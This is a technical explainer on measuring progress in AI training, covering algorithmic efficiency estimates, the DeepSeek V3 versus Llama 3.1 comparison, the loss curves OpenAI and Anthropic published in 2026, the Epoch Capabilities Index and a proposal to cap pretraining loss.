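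The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training, can't explain the missing loss gap, since both companies used the standard one, AdamW, but it may matter for later models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that three recent open-weight models, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, used a newer optimiser called Muon, and cites a result that it doubles compute efficiency. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found a much smaller gain of 10 to 15% fewer tokens for the same loss.

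The gain may also disappear in larger models. The curves in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) predict that Muon does slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. But the predicted difference is 0.002 nats, which is less than the curves' fitting error of 0.003 to 0.005.

### How fast recipes improve

Researchers usually measure progress in training recipes by how much the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a modified Chinchilla formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, letting effective parameters and effective data grow exponentially with time. It found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement per year.

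Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to place 179 models on one scale, then estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given position fell. In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, compiled these and other estimates, including one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and added his own guess:

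| Estimate | Improvement per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Scher (2025), overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's guess, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The intervals are wide because few developers disclose their compute and benchmarks seldom stay useful for long. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself and identifies this rate as the largest source of uncertainty in the answer.

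Ho also points out a false assumption in his 2024 paper, which treated all developers at a given date as having equally good recipes. The assumption fails badly for Llama and V3. Over the five months between them, 3-fold yearly progress would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.6, and 10-fold progress by a factor of 2.6. A factor of 9 or 11.5 is far larger than either, and even 3.6 exceeds both. Much of the difference must therefore reflect choices the two companies made at about the same time, such as Meta's decision to train a dense model.

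### Efficiency that grows with compute

The formula with mC treats m as a constant, but some improvements help more in larger runs. If a new recipe has the compute exponent γ′ instead of γ, and the floor is the same, then

m is proportional to C^(γ′/γ − 1)

Raising the exponent from 0.178 to 0.200 (an invented change) would make m grow by a third with every tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Most smaller changes to the transformer since 2017 gave a modest gain that was the same at every scale tested.

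They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that recipes had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from switching to transformers and from replacing Kaplan's allocation of compute with Chinchilla's, both of which help more at larger scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain was only about 20-fold. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters, but it implies that developers with more compute have gained more from the same ideas.

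The advantage of sparse experts also seems to grow with compute. For V3's design, the formula of Tian and colleagues gives an advantage of about 4 at 10^20 FLOP and 12 at V3's actual compute. Any single figure for m should therefore be given with the amount of compute, the test and the reference recipe.

### Objections to the comparison

The Pile is a public dataset, so either company may have trained on some of its test documents or on copies of them from elsewhere. This overlap could have lowered either model's loss without making the model better at predicting new text. A gap of 0.006 bits per byte is small enough for a modest difference in overlap to matter.

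Training data aimed at benchmarks could explain part of V3's lead in scores. Meta measured the effect by adding the GSM8K and MATH training questions to the last phase of pretraining. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data for its released models. If DeepSeek used more exam-like text, its scores would overstate how efficient its recipe is for other purposes. This objection doesn't affect the Pile result, because training on exam-like text would do little to lower loss on such varied text.

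A model can also save compute by learning from the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The smaller model's compute count excludes the compute used to train the larger one. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into V3 only during post-training, so this didn't affect the base-model scores above. Text from other AI models could still have entered either company's pretraining data through the web. Ho notes that effective compute describes such gains poorly, since distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without letting a developer at the frontier reach new ones.

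### When both sides use the same recipe

Meta's extra compute would still be an advantage if both companies used the same recipe. The refitted exponent implies that a model trained with DeepSeek's recipe and Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have 35% less reducible loss than V3. The advantage could be larger if efficiency grows with scale. By Tian and colleagues' formula, an 11.5-fold compute lead between two models of V3's design is equivalent to a 15-fold lead between dense models.

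DeepSeek published its architecture and training settings, so a rival could copy much of the recipe within months. A developer with a tenth of the chips can't close the hardware gap that way. But the companies with the most compute keep many of their methods secret, so an outsider can't assume that two developers have the same recipe at any given time.

DeepSeek's later models show both effects. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the base version of the smaller V4-Flash scores higher than V3.2 on most benchmarks despite having fewer total and active parameters. The larger V4-Pro scores higher than both on nearly every test. In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the best closed models by some months.

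## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

DeepSeek could measure the loss of Llama 3.1 405B because Meta had released the model. Outsiders can't measure the losses of OpenAI's or Anthropic's base models, and the two companies had rarely shared such figures. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve.

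### OpenAI's series

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own codebase. Weights & Biases, which makes machine-learning tools, says in its account of GPT-4.5's training that OpenAI keeps this code out of the training data. Public benchmarks had become unreliable because their questions, or close variants, often appeared in models' training data.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. Log-perplexity is the loss in nats per token.

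| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the later model gives the correct token about 16% more probability on average. This drop of 0.15 nats is three times the 0.048 nats that the refitted Chinchilla curve predicts from a tenfold compute lead at 10^25 FLOP, although that curve describes web text.

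Most of the fall in loss is recent. Loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, then began to drop with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, as thezvi points out.

### The case for loss, and four weaknesses

Pachocki thinks most of the techniques developers use to build AI systems only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, or equivalently a good compressor, on a very large amount of data. In his view, surprising new abilities mainly appear when prediction improves. A measure of prediction could therefore track general intelligence even if AI systems take over much of the work of developing new models. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

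Pachocki also names four weaknesses, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). One is that losses are hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. If Anthropic's tokenizer produced 30% more tokens for the same code (an invented figure), a model that predicted the code as well as OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 would have a loss of 0.58. It would seem to have passed the 0.68 to 0.70 range without being any better. Measuring loss in bits per byte would solve this problem, but the companies would still need to agree on a text to measure it on.

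Another weakness is that loss isn't tied to any test of what a model can do. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which capabilities will appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Loss also leaves out advances made after pretraining. For example, a model's written reasoning can greatly improve its answers but does not lower its loss. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so it is hard to say how much compute a further drop would take.

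### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two joined straight lines to the series and estimated from the data that the bend came in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before the bend and 0.156 nats a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss falls by 0.12 nats in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

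The factor of seven is imprecise, because the fit has four free parameters and uses only about a dozen data points. The Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR puts the factor between about 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model with an even lower loss.

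The held-out text could also distort the trend. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. A small sample matters less for comparisons than for absolute losses, since every model predicts the same tokens and an unusually easy file helps them all. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code might fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov tested open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that their losses on the three were strongly correlated. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's models could differ.

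### How much compute is 0.15 nats worth?

Turning the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 into a compute ratio means running the first step of the method backwards:

compute ratio = ((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/γ)

OpenAI has not published the floor E or the compute exponent γ for its code. The floor of about 1.8 nats from the Chinchilla refit can't apply, since OpenAI's losses are already well below it. The table is the author's own calculation. It uses four assumed floors and exponents from web text, with 0.18 as the central value and the lowest and highest exponents from the three Chinchilla fits as the bounds.

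| Assumed floor (nats) | Reducible loss removed | Compute ratio, γ = 0.155 | Compute ratio, γ = 0.18 | Compute ratio, γ = 0.196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 48% | 71 | 39 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 3,200 | 1,050 | 600 |

With the central exponent, the same measured drop in loss could represent about 3 times as much compute or more than 1,000 times as much, depending on the floor. The floor matters far more than the exponent here, and small-scale runs give poor estimates of it. A floor of zero is implausible, because even a perfect predictor could not guess every variable name and comment in a codebase. A floor of 0.7 would mean models could never reach the lower part of Pachocki's range.

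The next drop, from 0.76 to 0.69, is just as uncertain. It would take 1.7 times the compute if the floor is 0, 5.7 times if the floor is 0.5 and 24 times if the floor is 0.6.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, which makes the compute ratio more uncertain. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code (again an invented figure) and OpenAI did not correct for this, a loss of 0.76 nats per new token would equal 0.72 nats per old token. With a floor of 0.5, the compute ratio would then be about 30 instead of 13.

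All these ratios measure effective compute, which includes improvements in the training recipe. Over short periods, the yearly growth in effective compute that corresponds to a given slope is

growth factor = exp(yearly fall in loss / (γ × (L − E)))

At a loss of 0.85 with a floor of 0.5, the slope of 0.022 nats a year before the break corresponds to only 1.4-fold yearly growth in effective compute, and the slope of 0.156 nats a year after it corresponds to 12-fold growth. With a floor of 0.7, the estimate for the period before the break is still only 2.3-fold. Estimates based on loss suggest that better recipes alone should deliver about 3-fold growth a year, so OpenAI's pretraining seems to have progressed unusually slowly before 2026, unless the tokenizer change hid part of the fall in loss.

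### Delayed scaling as the simpler explanation

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for this slow period. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used its accumulated computing power for a few overlapping increases in scale. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

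The numbers in this account are at least plausible. If better recipes multiply effective compute by 3 each year, two years of progress multiply it by 9. With a floor of 0.5 and the borrowed exponent, applying that gain all at once to a model with a loss of 0.91 lowers the loss to 0.78 without any extra compute. Using 1.4 times as much compute then lowers it to 0.76. With a floor of 0.6, the recipes alone lower the loss to 0.81, and reaching 0.76 takes 4.4 times as much compute. OpenAI would therefore not need an unusual discovery or much help from AI to produce the drop.

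If gw is right, the slope should flatten again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and compute. Pachocki expects the opposite, and thinks a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI systems contributing to the discoveries. The internal model's lower loss can't settle the disagreement, because one more improvement is consistent with both views.

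### Anthropic's curve

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's series runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Kaplan warns readers to compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The numerical difference between the two companies' losses would therefore be meaningless.

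After Kaplan's post, METR updated its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the break was less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat until 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits gw's account, in which OpenAI had more catching up to do.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning produced large capability gains with almost no change in loss. Lorica highlights GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one of Kaplan's measures of capability.

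### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The ECI applies item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who have answered different questions. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, explains that it places models and benchmarks on the same scale and can estimate a model's position from whichever benchmarks it has taken. In the usual form,

expected score = sigmoid(a × (c − d))

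where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. A fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

Adding the same constant to every c and d leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every c and d while halving every a. Epoch AI therefore has to choose the zero point and the size of a point, which it does by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with a score of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130.

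Equal steps in ECI are equal steps in logits on any one benchmark. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an invented steepness of 0.1 per point, a model's score rises from 50% to 73% to 88% as its ECI rises from 140 to 150 to 160. Both steps add 10 ECI points and one logit, but the first adds 23 percentage points and the second 15. Whether they are equal gains in ability depends on what ability means. A different S-shaped curve could fit the benchmark scores about as well and rank the models in the same order, but space them differently.

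The spacing also depends on which benchmarks exist. Easy tests separate older models and hard tests separate newer ones, so a point near 110 reflects different skills from a point near 155. If most new tests cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning helps most, models trained with it will gain more points than they would on a broader selection of tests.

Meta's models give a rough idea of how large a gap a given compute ratio produces on this scale. Within each of the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, Meta trained models of different sizes on about the same number of tokens with similar recipes, so the compute ratio between two models is close to the ratio of their sizes. The gaps below are this report's calculations from Epoch AI's published scores.

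| Smaller model | Larger model | Compute ratio | ECI scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | about 10 | 98.4 and 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | about 9 | 115.4 and 125.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | about 6 | 125.5 and 129.0 | 3.5 |

The gap is smaller between the larger models, even allowing for the smaller ratio in the last row. This could reflect the shrinking loss gaps that the Chinchilla formula predicts, the spacing of the scale or noise. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 120 to 127 for the 70B model and 125 to 131 for the 405B model, so their true scores could be almost equal.

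### Equal loss, unequal capability

In Epoch AI's current table, GPT-4o scores about 129 points and o3 about 147, a gap of 18 points instead of the 22 in Lorica's figures. Both gaps are larger than any in the Llama table. thezvi's reading of the OpenAI chart gives two more pairs with similar losses.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months between releases | ECI scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
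| GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 | 33 | 126 and 153 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | 11 | 129 and 147 | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.5 | 14 | 138 and 159 | 21 |

The second step of the method relies on the assumption that two models with equal loss have equal scores, but these pairs are 18 to 27 points apart. That gap equals about 16 to 23 months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the best models since September 2024. The assumption can still hold for base models, but for finished products the gap is larger than the one a tenfold compute lead produced within the Llama families.

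Every pair compares a model that answers directly with one that reasons first, so the gaps include the introduction of reasoning, which can happen only once. Ivanov avoided this by studying only reasoning models. He took 19 open-weight models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model with a correction for its tokenizer. He then fitted

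ECI = constant + b × base model's loss + g × release date

The fit explains 90% of the variation in ECI (R² = 0.90). The coefficient g is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two reasoning models had equally good base models and one was released a year later, the later one would therefore score about 7 points higher. The scores of the best open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, and g is 52% of that rate.

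The OpenAI pairs gained 10 to 20 points a year at similar loss, compared with Ivanov's 6.9. The introduction of reasoning probably explains much of the difference, but closed developers may also improve their post-training faster.

His 52% also compares two different kinds of trend, because it divides 6.9 points, which describes a typical model in his sample, by 13.3 points, which describes only the best ones. He uses release date as a proxy for everything that improved over time apart from base-model loss, which includes post-training but could also include more careful preparation for popular benchmarks. Restricting the sample to a single developer changed the estimate more than his other checks did, though 52% stayed within the error bars in every check. He left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it didn't fit on his machine.

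In a comparison of two developers, b matters as well as g. An R² of 0.90 from only two inputs suggests that, among models released at about the same time, those with lower base-model loss still tend to score higher. A lead in pretraining would then still help after reinforcement learning, provided the rival's post-training is equally recent.

### Why the capability indices did not bend

The fall in OpenAI's loss became about seven times steeper in 2026, which should have made its scores climb faster if lower loss brings higher capability. The scores sped up only modestly. The ECI of OpenAI's standard models rose by 10.6 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2, and by 7.8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 13 a year. This speed-up could be noise, since the 90% intervals extend between about 1 and 3 points on either side of these scores.

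The ECI trend steepened earlier, while OpenAI's loss was flat. The best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the best models since reasoning arrived in September 2024. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separates the trend by company. OpenAI's scores accelerated in 2024, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations, and that Anthropic started later. Others attribute the later acceleration to coding agents speeding up AI research, but that would not explain the one in 2024, when agents were still weak.

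In a research note of 5 December 2026, summarised by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible reason why loss and capability broke trend at different times. The ECI and METR's own Capability Index let models write as many tokens as they like before answering, and models differ in how well they use those extra tokens. If a developer makes its models better at this, benchmark scores can rise while base-model loss barely changes. How much OpenAI's models relied on lower base-model loss and how much on better use of extra tokens has varied over time. METR says that such notes get less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent the whole organisation's view.

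The ECI could have risen steadily if better use of tokens drove most of the progress in 2024 and 2025 and better base models drove more of it in 2026. But gains from token use would have had to slow just as gains from pretraining sped up, which would be quite a coincidence unless OpenAI moved people and compute from one to the other. A simpler possibility is that the ECI is poor at showing an acceleration, because the spacing of its scale depends on the available tests and its scores are uncertain by a few points.

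Researchers could help test METR's explanation by measuring how models with different base losses perform when they can write only a fixed number of tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under a tight limit should have risen faster after February 2026, in step with the fall in loss.

### The proposal to limit loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Supporters like that loss is a concrete number. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers it to a limit on compute alone, which would miss gains in efficiency. Larsen and colleagues think a loss limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have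 an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Lorica also relays Anthropic's worries that developers would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. If Ivanov's estimate holds for closed models, a cap on loss would slow progress to about half its normal speed. He adds that this would still be better than no slowdown and might be the right amount.
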